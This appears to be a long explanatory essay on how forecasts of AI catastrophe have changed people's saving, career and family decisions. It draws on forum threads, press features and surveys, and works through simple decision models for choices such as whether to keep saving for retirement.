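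Another commenter accepted that alignment was hard, but didn't see how this could put the chance of success below 1%. The commenter argued that a hundred times as many researchers might include a few exceptionally able ones, and that Yudkowsky would need a further argument that even they would fail. The commenter asked him for separate estimates of when AGI would arrive, whether anyone would have a workable method by then, and whether governments could get everybody to use it.

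Bensinger replied by quoting Yudkowsky's reasons for avoiding dates, one of which was that timelines "are not great for one's mental health". That may be a good reason to withhold an estimate, but readers then can't check the most alarming part of the forecast. About a week later the commenter concluded from recent developments in AI that AGI was most likely 5 to 15 years away and that it was time to raise the alarm among influential people.

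Others thought Yudkowsky had given up on politics too early. One reader thought government policy had a better than 50% chance of preventing disaster if people tried it seriously. A sceptic told this reader to start with something easier, such as a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. MIRI's later campaign for a worldwide halt is closer to this reader's position than to the post's, although MIRI has never put the odds that high.

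One of Yudkowsky's colleagues described him as "still some guy who can be wrong about things" and added that most people working full time on alignment thought the risk was far lower than he did.

### What readers did next

The essay motivated some readers instead of making them despair. One had assumed that experts had the problem under control, and now decided to try to solve it. This reader planned to spend four days thinking to see whether they could make any progress, and after that probably to continue as a hobby, because they knew of no suitable employers in Europe. A second reader had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient my life", and a third would no longer leave the problem to experts. None of the three mentioned leaving a job or a degree.

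One regular commenter repeatedly pointed such people to an introductory course, career advice or small local discussion groups. When someone pessimistic about the whole field declined these suggestions, the commenter encouraged them to consider other ways of helping, but said it was understandable if they thought the odds were too poor to bother.

A newcomer who was still a minor received similar suggestions. Somebody mentioned a fellowship for high-school students, and the newcomer applied. Another person advised them to get onto the introductory course by lying about their age or not mentioning it. The newcomer replied that they had firm rules against lying, but might try not mentioning it. This was bad advice to give a teenager, and it shows how casually an online community can recruit. People in the exchange offered a lot of encouragement, and nobody made threats or tried to shame anyone.

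The essay may have brought in many others. One commenter, drawing on conversations with newcomers, later wrote that it might be the main reason most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so. Another thought this quite unlikely. A third wouldn't go as far as "most", but had heard newcomers cite it more often than any other post. Such conversations are subject to a selection effect, because readers who had turned away from the subject would not have been there to talk about it.

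One reader in the thread said their brother had already decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed alarmist and "culty". The reader couldn't blame him for refusing to engage with what looked like a doomsday cult. Someone objected that this would be an odd cult, since it required no contributions, promised no salvation and had no formal hierarchy. Those are real differences, but a group with no membership rules can still put informal pressure on people.

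More recent judgements are as much about MIRI's conduct as the essay's tone. In a discussion after the 2025 book came out, one commenter said MIRI had been much more willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists before 2022, and had since become openly critical. Another, less friendly commenter wanted MIRI to examine why its earlier approach had ever seemed sensible.

Another complaint is that Yudkowsky spoke too late. One forum member discussed the anger a supporter might feel on learning that Yudkowsky had realised by 2015 that he had no workable plan but didn't say so until 2022. The same person argued that Yudkowsky had no moral duty to publish his forecasts. Anyone who had seen Soares's 5% estimate in 2014 would have had some warning, but an organisation can be pessimistic and still have a plan, and donors might reasonably have wanted to know that this one didn't.

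Forum members were still linking to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in 2026. One August post linked to it while discussing whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics (the use of genetic technology in having children) to help. In 2022 a reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested cloning geniuses, or selecting embryos for intelligence, to produce better alignment researchers, and received the reply "Sounds dignified to me". The children would have needed about twenty years to grow up.

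## How many people have changed their lives because of AI forecasts?

At least twenty people have said publicly that AI forecasts changed how they save, work, look after their health or plan a family. They spoke to a journalist or answered a question on a forum, so we can't infer from them what share of the AI safety community has done the same. Very few of them had stopped paying into a pension. Polls of the general public use much better samples, but they mostly measure fear of losing a job to AI, which can lead people to save more, rather than fear of an AI catastrophe.

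### The preppers in the press

In August 2025, Business Insider published a feature by Rob Price about people preparing for advanced AI. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarises it and describes eight of the people Price spoke to or quoted.

The most dramatic case is an AI researcher whom Price calls Henry. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will begin to threaten humanity within a few years, and he wants to build a shelter with air filters and three years' worth of food to protect against germs made with AI's help. Two other people earn money from similar fears. One founded a company that sells such shelters for $39,000, and the other has built a "survival sanctuary" in Southeast Asia and helps clients set up their own.

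The other five were not preparing for the end of the world. A former Facebook analyst thought he had a few years left to build wealth for his children before AI could do his kind of work, and a hedge fund executive warned freelancers that their jobs would not come back. A software engineer had taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics, but only after a hand injury ended his programming career. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on a podcast that he no longer saved for retirement, because he expected the world to be transformed and found it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until he was 60. That does not necessarily mean he expected to die. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who is sceptical of such predictions, had slightly increased his savings because of AI.

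One of the eight had stopped saving and another was saving more. Two researchers, Bricken and Soares, have spoken publicly under their own names about their retirement saving. Soares hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. But a feature about preppers mostly covers people who prepare, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues carry on as usual.

### Four forum discussions

Discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum are a little more informative, because some people in them said they had changed nothing. The 2022 LessWrong post *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* asked whether readers' timelines had affected their personal lives, for example their savings, relationships or health. A similar EA Forum post from around the same time asked about careers, investments and donations, and whether people felt "existential terror or excitement".

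The other two discussions are about retirement. In 2024 an effective altruist in London published an essay on the EA Forum about several years of worrying about AI, and many of the comments were about pensions. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users in November whether they had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on their bucket lists.

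About thirty people described their own lives in these discussions. The table counts what they reported. The numbers are minimums because some answers were too vague to classify. One person can appear in several rows.

| What people reported | EA Forum, 2022 | LessWrong, 2022 | EA Forum, 2024 | LessWrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving less, spending more or seeing less point in a pension | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
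| Still saving or investing | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Putting off children, or feeling unsure about having them | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing career plans or priorities at work | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking less care of long-term health | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving more, or giving to different causes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeking out experiences or relationships | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing little or nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

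Few of these changes were drastic. One person had opted out of workplace pensions. Another had reduced payments into a 401(k), an American retirement account, and was investing more for the near term. They did this because the money in the 401(k) would be out of reach for almost four decades. A third had been trying to save 70% of their income and was now happy with 30–50%, which is still far more than most people save.

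Only one person had postponed having a child. When their timelines shortened in 2020, they put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely. They wrote "This sucks", because they and their wife could have had the child by now. Someone else was reconsidering whether to have children, and another felt torn. A newly qualified doctor in India expected to be dead before 50 but still fully intended to marry and have children, reasoning that even a short life would be worth living.

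The doctor also wanted to emigrate soon, in case AI wrecked the Indian economy, and had ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. In the same LessWrong discussion, someone was leaving particle physics for alignment research, and someone else had dropped a plan to earn a high salary and donate it. On the EA Forum, one person described spending two-thirds of their time working in San Francisco while their wife and child lived in Boston.

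Many of the changes were small, and some made people happier. One LessWrong user asked out their crushes and wrote, "Worked out well for me." Another got back together with a partner of about ten years. A recluse who feared dying before 40 said they had done nothing about it yet, but later went to stay on a friend's organic farm after another user urged them to try. Someone who ground their teeth was leaning against getting a mouth guard because the damage might come too late to matter.

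Four people on LessWrong had changed little or nothing. One was already committed to a different task that took up all their energy, and another, nearly 70, didn't worry much about their own future. A third saw little point in preparing for either outcome beyond owning a broad index fund. The fourth, a parent of two young daughters, often wondered which careers to encourage but wrote that they "mainly do nothing about it".

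### The workplace where nobody saved

The London essay's title says that nobody at one organisation pays into a pension, a much stronger claim than the story in the essay supports. At a party in 2022, an alignment researcher told the writer that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. We don't know which workplace it was or how many people worked there, and the writer warns that their memory of the conversation is only so-so.

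The essay also mentions a PhD student in machine learning who believed that AI would probably kill him. He left his PhD and felt much better, though he still expected AI to kill him. His forecast was clearly part of the reason he left, but so was loneliness, because everyone else in his lab treated the danger as science fiction.

The writer wondered for weeks about paying less into a pension. Two people replied that they were still saving for retirement. A third, who had just seen that week's new AI models, regretted every pension contribution they had made.

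Annapurna asked people who had stopped saving to explain why. The first two people to reply, both within hours, had not stopped. One thought the prospect of a permanent underclass was no reason to save less. The other was being more careful with money to get through the strange times they expected, and thought that even people who expect to die soon should plan for surviving.

### Why the forum answers mislead

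As with the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, people with a story to tell are more likely to reply, which can make life changes look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 people read a post asking whether AI has changed their lives, and it has for 20 of them. If half of those 20 reply, and 1% of everyone else does, there will be about ten replies from each group. About half the replies will then describe a changed life, even though this is true of only 2% of the readers.

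The forums may also miss people who have left a job and now avoid the subject of AI, and we can't correct for this without knowing how many there are.

The cases may not be independent either. Thorstad told Price that many people in Silicon Valley live and work with others who think alike, read the same forums and listen to the same podcasts, and that they find it hard to give up an extreme view of AI once they are deeply committed to it. If so, people who have stopped saving may be concentrated in a few households and workplaces. Several striking reports could then come from one small circle, which would give a visitor a very wrong idea of the rest of the field.

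It is also hard to know how much of a change is due to AI. One person in the LessWrong discussion had saved obsessively in their twenties to retire early, and now spent more. They mentioned short timelines, but had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them. Another had stopped worrying about Covid because they thought AI made a long life less likely, but added that they probably wouldn't be worrying anyway, now that the variants were milder.

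### What reader surveys measure

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking the same questions of people who have nothing dramatic to report. Volunteers run an unofficial survey of LessWrong users, which received 558 responses in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The 2024 survey asked "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?", meaning the point when AI transforms the world beyond recognition. The median answer was 2040 in both years.

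The organisers also asked whether respondents were planning to have children, or to have more of them.

| Planning more children? | 2023 (539 answers) | 2024 (272 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| No | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Uncertain | 26.5% | 27.2% |

The answers barely changed, but the median forecast barely changed either, so we wouldn't expect much of an effect. We also can't tell from the answers why anyone said no. In 2024, 83% of respondents had no children, but many would have been childless whatever they thought about AI, because half were 31 or younger and about four in five were men.

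A researcher could check whether people who expect the singularity soon are less likely to want children than people of the same age who expect it later. The numbers would be small, though, because only 62 people in the 2024 survey said outright that they belonged to the AI alignment community. If 5% of them had stopped saving for retirement, that would be three people.

A larger survey would give a more precise answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses from readers of a blog that is popular with rationalists. If 5% of them had made a particular change, the random error in that figure would be only about half a percentage point. But many of the blog's readers don't work on AI safety, and a large sample doesn't correct for the bias that comes from people choosing whether to take part.

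A February 2026 survey posted on the EA Forum covers event attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The median attendee saw a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Nearly three-quarters saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2035. Short timelines were therefore common in this group, but the published results cover only the attendees' forecasts and how they would allocate resources, not personal decisions such as whether to save for a pension.

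To measure changed behaviour, a survey would have to ask everyone what they had done about their pension, job and family plans, and what they would have done without AI. It would need to cover each choice separately, because people can be radical in one area and conventional in another. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, a post about a family budget, Kaufman reports donating 81% of adjusted gross income in 2025 while putting $4,300 a month into retirement savings. The LessWrong survey would be a convenient place for such questions, and its organiser asked readers to suggest new ones in November 2025.

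### Parents and workers in 2026

Far more members of the public say that AI has affected their plans, but most of them are worried about work. Someone who expects AI to take their job may want to save more, while someone who expects it to kill them may see less reason to save.

*One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) presents the figure in its title as evidence that anxiety about AI is shrinking families' college funds. Prior also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, answered "Probably not" when a mother asked him whether she should save for college for her four- and five-year-olds.

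Credit Karma, a personal finance company, commissioned the Harris Poll to survey 921 American parents of schoolchildren in April 2026 for *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures*. Fifteen percent said they had already reduced their college saving because concerns about AI's effect on their children's future had made them less certain that college would be worth the cost. The poll's margin of error is 4.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 20%. The poll relied on the parents' own reports and did not check them against account records.

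Prior leaves out that 34% of parents were saving more to give their children a financial cushion. That is more than twice as many as had cut their college saving, though some may have done both. The parents' worries were about careers. Half said job stability was among the most important considerations for their children's future, and 76% feared the rules for success would change before their children started work. A parent who moves money from a college fund to general savings is still planning for a long life.

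Credit Karma's larger numbers should be read more cautiously. It reports that 78% of parents are changing their financial planning because of AI, but this includes parents who are only "thinking more" about teaching their children financial independence. Among the 77% who said something was stopping them from making all the changes they wanted, the most common reason was a preference for waiting until their child was older and seeing what happened.

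Research on workers suggests that fear of unemployment does not always make people save. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* examines the employed members of a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 heads of household, whom the New York Fed surveyed in December 2024 and December 2025. In 2025, about 10% of these workers feared losing their own job to AI. Among all workers in the panel, the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% in 2024 to 21% in 2025.

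After adjusting for income, age and other differences, the economists found that workers who feared for their jobs were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. The economists were surprised, because people who expect to lose income usually have a reason to save while they can. They suggest that some of these workers were already short of money, or expected to be. Rising prices seem to have mattered more than worry about AI. In the 2025 data, being able to afford less than the year before had about twice the effect.

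These are expectations, and the workers may not have acted on them. The Boston Fed economists also define saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so someone who planned to move money from a bank account into shares could count as saving less.

In the Philadelphia Fed's April survey (2026), employed people were very likely to agree that AI was affecting the job market as a whole, but very likely to disagree that it was directly affecting their own job or career opportunities.

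## Should personal decisions follow one's AI forecast at all?

Many people who expect AI to transform or end the world soon still save money, book holidays and see the dentist. This can be consistent with their forecast, even if it looks to an outsider like denial or disbelief, because a forecast alone doesn't determine what someone should do. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 60% still has to ask what each option would be worth in each possible future, and how badly off they would be if the forecast turned out wrong.

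### Acting on what you believe

People make forecasts to guide their actions, so someone who has raised their estimated probability of superintelligence by 2032 from 5% to 50% should expect some of their plans to change. If none do, they may have kept the forecast apart from the rest of their thinking. Mowshowitz writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that many people do this. He thinks it has a downside but that there are much worse ways to react.

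John-Clark Levin, who has studied the path to superhuman AI since 2010, thinks that AGI will probably arrive within a decade and that people who agree should live differently now. He wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* because people kept asking what they should change in their daily lives if he was right.

Acting early on a forecast can help, as it did for Benjamin Todd during the Covid pandemic. He left London for the countryside in time, which made the following year much more pleasant, he said in August 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. He also wished that 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he then ran, had published its Covid advice a week sooner. The podcast's host had also seen the pandemic coming earlier than most people, but felt there was nothing he could do with the information.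 Todd benefited because he had an option that was fairly cheap and easy to undo.

A change in a forecast affects a decision only if it crosses the point at which a different option becomes best. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A rise from 15% to 25% changes what they do, but a rise from 30% to 90% doesn't. Similarly, a huge change in someone's AI forecast may leave most of their plans unchanged, while a small one may change a single plan that was already a close call. The advice to act on one's beliefs is sound, but of little use to someone who hasn't worked out where that point lies.

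People can also accept the forecast but misjudge how to respond to it. Anna Salamon, a prominent rationalist, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* in 2022 after people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Her first principle is that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. It makes sense to drop everything for a house fire, which will be over within hours. But if the emergency could last ten years, someone who gives up exercise and friends will suffer for it long before the end.

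### The case for a mostly normal life

Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that AI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built AGI reasonably soon. Under the heading "Normal Life is Worth Living", he still advised readers to live mostly as they otherwise would.

One of his reasons is that the future may turn out to be normal. People who haven't planned for that worry about it, and their families and colleagues find them harder to rely on. They may also find it harder to admit a mistake, because they would then have to face what they have given up.

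His other main reason is that there are few good ways to trade a normal future for a better present. Extra spending brings less and less pleasure, and living as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for a week or a month but not for years. Even the shortest timelines he had seen left enough time for the consequences to arrive. He gives the example of a loan due in 2033. Borrowers who intend to repay it must start preparing now, so they have gained little, while those who don't intend to will be in serious trouble if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. He makes an exception for mortgages.

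The argument about loans and spending is strong because it depends only on a fair chance of reaching the repayment date. He bases the psychological claims on his own observation and concedes that people differ. He also allows more change than the slogan suggests, advising readers to do the most important things on their bucket lists early and to give fun a somewhat higher priority.

"Normal" is also vague. The machine-learning student who left his PhD could have cited this advice for staying or for leaving, since it is normal to finish a degree and also normal to leave a place where you are lonely.

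Part of the essay is out of date. In its opening passage, written in 2023, Mowshowitz thought it plausible that AI would level off not far above its abilities at the time, which has not happened. One LessWrong reader wanted to send the essay to somebody who had just taken in the danger, but felt that this passage no longer applied. Another reader still linked to the essay often and thought its core messages were true. Most of them are, since they depend on people having several more years ahead of them, whatever AI does in that time, though the hope of a normal future now supports them less than it did.

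### Planning for the worlds where the choice matters

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, defends making ordinary plans even if an ordinary future is unlikely. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024) he wrote that he could see serious changes coming within two to five years. He planned for them at work, where building a detection system was urgent because better AI would make it easier to design a pathogen, but he mostly ignored them at home. He used past returns and electricity prices to decide on solar panels, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead and saved for retirement.

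He reasoned that extremely capable AI would probably turn out either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how wisely he saved or invested. His private decisions make the most difference if AI is only about as important as the internet, so he plans for that case.

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40% chance, abundance 30% and an ordinary future 30%, and is deciding whether to save part of their pay each year. The table shows how well their later life goes, scored on an arbitrary scale.

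| World | Chance | Score if they save | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary future | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Average | | 48 | 45 |

Saving scores 3 points higher than spending, and the whole difference comes from the ordinary future. If that future had only a 3% chance, saving would still score 0.3 points higher. As long as savers and spenders fare equally well in each of the other two futures, the better choice depends only on the ordinary one, however unlikely it is. Soares and the least worried economist on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should then make the same choice.

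Kaufman applies this argument only to life outside his work. That limit is essential because the table assumes that a person's choice doesn't affect which outcome occurs. The assumption is reasonable for a decision about savings, but people who work on AI safety or pathogen detection are trying to make catastrophe less likely, so the argument can't be used to decide whether to take such a job.

### Where the three-world argument fails

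The table leaves out the years before the outcome. Money spent this year can be enjoyed even if everyone dies in 2032, and a person who saves it gives up that enjoyment. Suppose spending the money adds 2 points of enjoyment now, whichever future follows. Compared with spending, saving is then 2 points worse in catastrophe and in abundance, and 8 points better instead of 10 in the ordinary future. At the original probabilities, saving is still better, but by only 1 point on average.

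The forecast now matters, because saving is worth 10 points multiplied by the chance of an ordinary future, minus the 2 points of lost enjoyment. The two options are equal when that chance is 20%, and spending is better by 1 point when it is 10%. Kaufman's conclusion therefore holds best for decisions that require little sacrifice today, such as choosing between two similar investments, and worst for those that require a large sacrifice now for a reward decades away.

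The other failure is that the three worlds don't cover every possibility. AI could take over most paid work without killing anyone or making everyone rich, at least for a while. People could then live on their savings, and those without any would depend on the state or their families. Suppose this world has a 20% chance, the ordinary future has only 10%, and savings are worth 20 points when wages collapse.

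| World | Chance | Net gain from saving |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 40% | −2 |
| Abundance | 30% | −2 |
| Mass unemployment | 20% | +18 |
| Ordinary future | 10% | +8 |
| Average | | +3 |

With three worlds and a 10% chance of an ordinary future, the person should spend. Once they count mass unemployment, they should save, and by a wider margin than before. Someone who moves probability from "AI will be no big deal" to "AI will take my job" has changed their forecast a great deal but still has good reason to save.

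The 20 points are open to dispute. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace workers would make capital, including factories and data centres, more important relative to human labour. But one participant in the discussion of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* doubts that most LessWrong readers have time to build enough capital to live on for the rest of their lives, and expects consumer goods to become far cheaper. The same person still recommends an emergency fund. Savings that cover a few years' expenses could help someone through a bad transition, even if they could never live on their investments permanently.

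Abundance may not benefit everyone equally either. A commenter on Kaufman's post suggested that a person's health, money and power at some crucial moment could determine whether they live for the next million years. The commenter admitted to not living by this idea, which was sensible. Even a tiny chance of a prize that large could justify giving up almost anything today for a slightly better position later, and nobody knows enough about such a world to say which sacrifices would help.

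### Todd's guide to preparing

Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, starts from nearly the same principle as Kaufman but reaches different advice. On the podcast, he described the view that AI will bring "death or abundance" and that nothing people do now will change how they fare. He advised setting those futures aside, unless they make up something like 99% of the probability, and preparing for the ones in which preparation helps. Kaufman mainly has in mind a world where AI changes little, while Todd also considers a turbulent period in which AI pushes down wages but money still buys things.

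He therefore recommends saving more, getting to know people who follow AI closely, and developing skills that are either closely related to AI or very hard for it to replace. He also suggests living outside a big city and becoming a citizen of a country likely to grow rich from AI, such as the United States. He recommends exercise, time with friends, healthy routines and perhaps a therapist for resilience, though he admits these suggestions aren't original.

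The main argument for most of these preparations is that they would be worth doing anyway. Someone who saves more, sees friends and learns useful skills loses little if AI progress stalls. Emigration is different. Todd thought American citizenship might take five to seven years to get, and said he wasn't trying for it, partly because moving would be too great a personal sacrifice.

He also suggests delaying tasks that AI would do much better in five years, and hurrying those that will lose their value. He chose to write about AI before effective altruism for this reason. If AI was about to take off, writing about it was urgent, and if it wasn't, he could return to effective altruism later. This approach works well for choosing between two projects that can each wait, but it is riskier for anything that gets harder with age.

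Preparing for disasters is similarly useful only in some scenarios. One EA Forum writer points out that stockpiles can't save anyone from an AI that kills everybody and aren't needed if life goes on as usual. They might help in an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack. The writer suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations, then going back to trying to prevent the disaster. By comparison, some shelters sold to preppers cost $39,000.

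### Planning with a wide forecast

The examples above treat the worlds as known and their probabilities as fixed, but people don't know either very well. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's future, argued in 2026 that people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much, he says, that anyone with a narrow range of dates must assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Many of those people also have wide ranges.

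Ord used Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, as an example. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord's own forecast, for AI capable of transforming civilisation, had a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

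Ord was mostly advising people who want to influence how AI turns out. He thinks they should guard against AI arriving early and also start projects that need many years to succeed. A movement can do both by having different people prepare for different dates. One person is much less able to do this, since nobody can both finish a six-year course and leave it in the first year. A wide forecast is therefore a reason to prefer personal plans that would turn out tolerably whether AI comes in two years or thirty.

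Ord's reasoning about books shows how to discount a long plan for the chance that AI arrives first. He thought a new book would take about five years to have a real effect, and gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then. If a late book is worthless, the project keeps 80% of its expected value, so it could easily remain his best option. For someone who puts that chance at 60%, it would keep only 40%, and they would have more reason to choose something that brings benefits along the way. Learning the piano, for example, is a bigger risk for someone who hates every lesson and hopes to enjoy playing in 2036 than for someone who enjoys it every year.

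A commenter on Ord's essay replied that most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on short timelines. They saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and thought that work aimed at an early arrival would do more good because that situation is more dangerous and fewer people are prepared for it. Even if this is right, it doesn't carry over to private life, because a safety researcher's pension and kitchen renovation matter least if AI comes soon, even though their work may have the most influence then.

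Todd takes a middle view on careers. Speaking to 80,000 Hours in May 2026, he described three possibilities: AI researchers are automated within a couple of years, this takes until the early 2030s, or progress stalls, possibly for decades. He said most people shouldn't act as if it were "three years or nothing", though he saw a case for more urgency than ten years ago.

A plan that is tolerable but mediocre in every future can be worse than a good bet. Preferring the tolerable plan makes most sense when the bad result would be hard to bear, such as poverty in old age. Someone choosing between two holidays can just take the one they expect to enjoy more.

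### Reversible choices and the value of waiting

Forecasts also change faster than many plans can. Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period. Individual forecasters also revise their dates. If someone had resolved to stop saving whenever Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding fell before 2029, they would have kept saving in January 2026 and stopped in April, when the AI Futures Project reported his new date.

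If a person can easily undo a decision, later changes in their AI forecast do little harm. When a decision is hard to undo, waiting may be worthwhile even if acting now looks better than never acting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

Suppose someone is considering an irreversible step that would gain them 10 points if AI arrives soon and lose them 20 if it doesn't. They think there is a 70% chance that AI will arrive soon. Acting now would gain them an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. Waiting a year would reduce the possible gain to 8, but they could then act only if new evidence pointed to an early arrival.

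| What the person does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Acts now | +1.0 |
| Never acts | 0 |
| Waits for evidence that is right 80% of the time | +3.3 |
| Waits and learns the truth | +5.6 |

Waiting for evidence that is wrong one time in five is still more than three times as good as acting immediately. Almost all of the benefit comes from avoiding the 20-point loss. If the person could easily undo the step, the loss would be small and there would be less reason to wait.

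It is unclear how much people will learn by waiting. Ord thinks the doubt about timing probably won't go away until the events arrive. Todd is more hopeful, arguing that companies will find it hard to keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the current rate beyond roughly 2028–2032. If AI hasn't started to speed up its own development by then, that will probably take much longer. On this view, people should learn a good deal in the next few years about which future they are in, and an irreversible decision made just before they do would be badly timed.

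Waiting can also have serious downsides, as Todd found with his Covid advice. People also give things up to keep their options open, for example by renting when they would prefer to own, or by holding cash that could have earned more elsewhere. Kaufman came to suspect that his solar panels had been a mistake, even if the return on them was good, because he could no longer use the money for anything else. This departs slightly from his own rule, since the money would be most useful if the future turned out not to be ordinary.

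It helps to decide in advance what would justify a drastic step. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing a plan down without carrying it out yet, and warns readers not to cash in all their savings on a prediction that may be wrong. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Todd followed a public forecast of the chance of a nuclear attack on London. He would consider leaving if the chance rose sharply, so he didn't have to read the news all day or move house because of a frightening headline.

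### Borrowing somebody else's number

Few people can forecast AI from scratch, so most start from an estimate they have heard. Mowshowitz tells anyone who is losing sleep or making major decisions over AI to develop their own understanding instead of adopting his view or that of the people around them. He recalls an earlier scare in which people he knew took drastic steps because of beliefs that had largely spread from friend to friend, and he asks readers to consider whether the same is happening with AI.

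Someone else's forecast can mislead even when that person is honest and well informed. The commenter who defended short timelines said the probabilities they state publicly are usually closer to their independent view than to their final view, which also accounts for other experts' opinions. They do this to keep people from deferring to one another in a circle. The practice helps readers who combine many forecasts, but a reader who plans their life around that one figure may end up more confident than the person who gave it.

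Agreement among friends is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five housemates all say 2028 because they listened to the same podcast, their answers amount to one forecast. Todd's advice to build a network of informed people is good, but the sources he listed on the podcast included Mowshowitz's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten and the 80,000 Hours podcast, which are all popular in the same circles. A reader who follows only these will learn a lot about AI but hear less from people who expect it to develop slowly. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord described 14 mistakes people make about timelines, so even careful readers of forecasts can go wrong in many ways.

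Copying someone's decision is riskier than adopting their forecast. Soares's decision not to pay into his retirement account reflects his income, his other savings and what he would do if he were wrong, as well as his belief about AI. A 22-year-old who shares that belief may differ from him in all those other respects.

### A short test

Someone facing a particular decision can ask five questions:

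1. In which futures would the options leave me better or worse off, counting the years before anything happens and the possibility that AI takes my job?
2. How likely would those futures have to be for me to change my mind, and would a well-informed person who disagrees with me give a figure on the other side of that line?
3. If I turned out to be wrong, what would it cost to reverse the decision in three years?
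4. What could I learn by waiting a year, and what would I lose?
5. Would I still do it if nobody I know ever found out?

The last question is there because people may take a drastic step just to prove to others that they mean what they say, which Mowshowitz considers a very poor motive.

The LessWrong user who ground their teeth and doubted that a mouth guard was worth getting should get one. A guard costs some money and is a nuisance at night. If worn-down teeth would be ten times as bad, the guard is worth having as long as there is more than a 10% chance of reaching a future in which people still need their own teeth and dentists can't easily repair them. Almost every forecast in the field implies a higher chance than that. Enamel also doesn't grow back, so waiting a year would mean another year of permanent wear, whereas the user can stop wearing a guard at any time.

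## Does it make sense to stop saving for retirement?

A person with a forecast as extreme as Soares's can have good reason to save much less than usual, and sometimes nothing. Saving nothing makes sense only if they expect other income in old age, and even then they shouldn't turn down an employer's contribution. Someone who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe over the next thirty years should save almost as much as they otherwise would.

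### What Soares and Hendrycks said

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article, Wong (2025) reported that Soares was not putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Soares said the same on a podcast fourteen months later. The account is a 401(k) he opened at Google, according to Gioino, and he left the company in 2014. He estimated the chance of catastrophe within a decade at more than 50%, but he gave that estimate in 2026, so we can't infer from it what he expected when he stopped contributing about ten years earlier. He also said that he doesn't think the catastrophe is inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it.

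Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, gave Wong a different reason. He expected AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around. Soares expects to be dead by then, while Hendrycks's main point is that the economy will have changed. Full automation might make retirement savings unnecessary, but it might also leave people with nothing else to live on.

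### From a forecast to a savings rate

If the danger is the same every year, a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years implies a hazard rate (the chance per year, given that it hasn't happened yet) of about 6.9%. The chance of surviving is 50% after ten years, 25% after twenty and 12.5% after thirty. On this forecast, a 35-year-old has a one in eight chance of retiring at 65.

Economists often study saving with a model of two periods, work and retirement. Suppose a worker earns income only in the first period, saves a share s of it, and has a probability p of reaching the second. Suppose also that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call log utility. The worker then chooses s to maximise

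ln(1 − s) + p ln(s).

At the best choice, saving one more dollar adds as much expected utility in retirement as it takes away during working life, so 1/(1 − s) = p/s, which gives s = p/(1 + p). A worker who is certain to reach retirement saves half their income, while one with a 12.5% chance saves 11%. The rate of return doesn't change this share, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also reduces the amount needed, and under log utility the two effects cancel.

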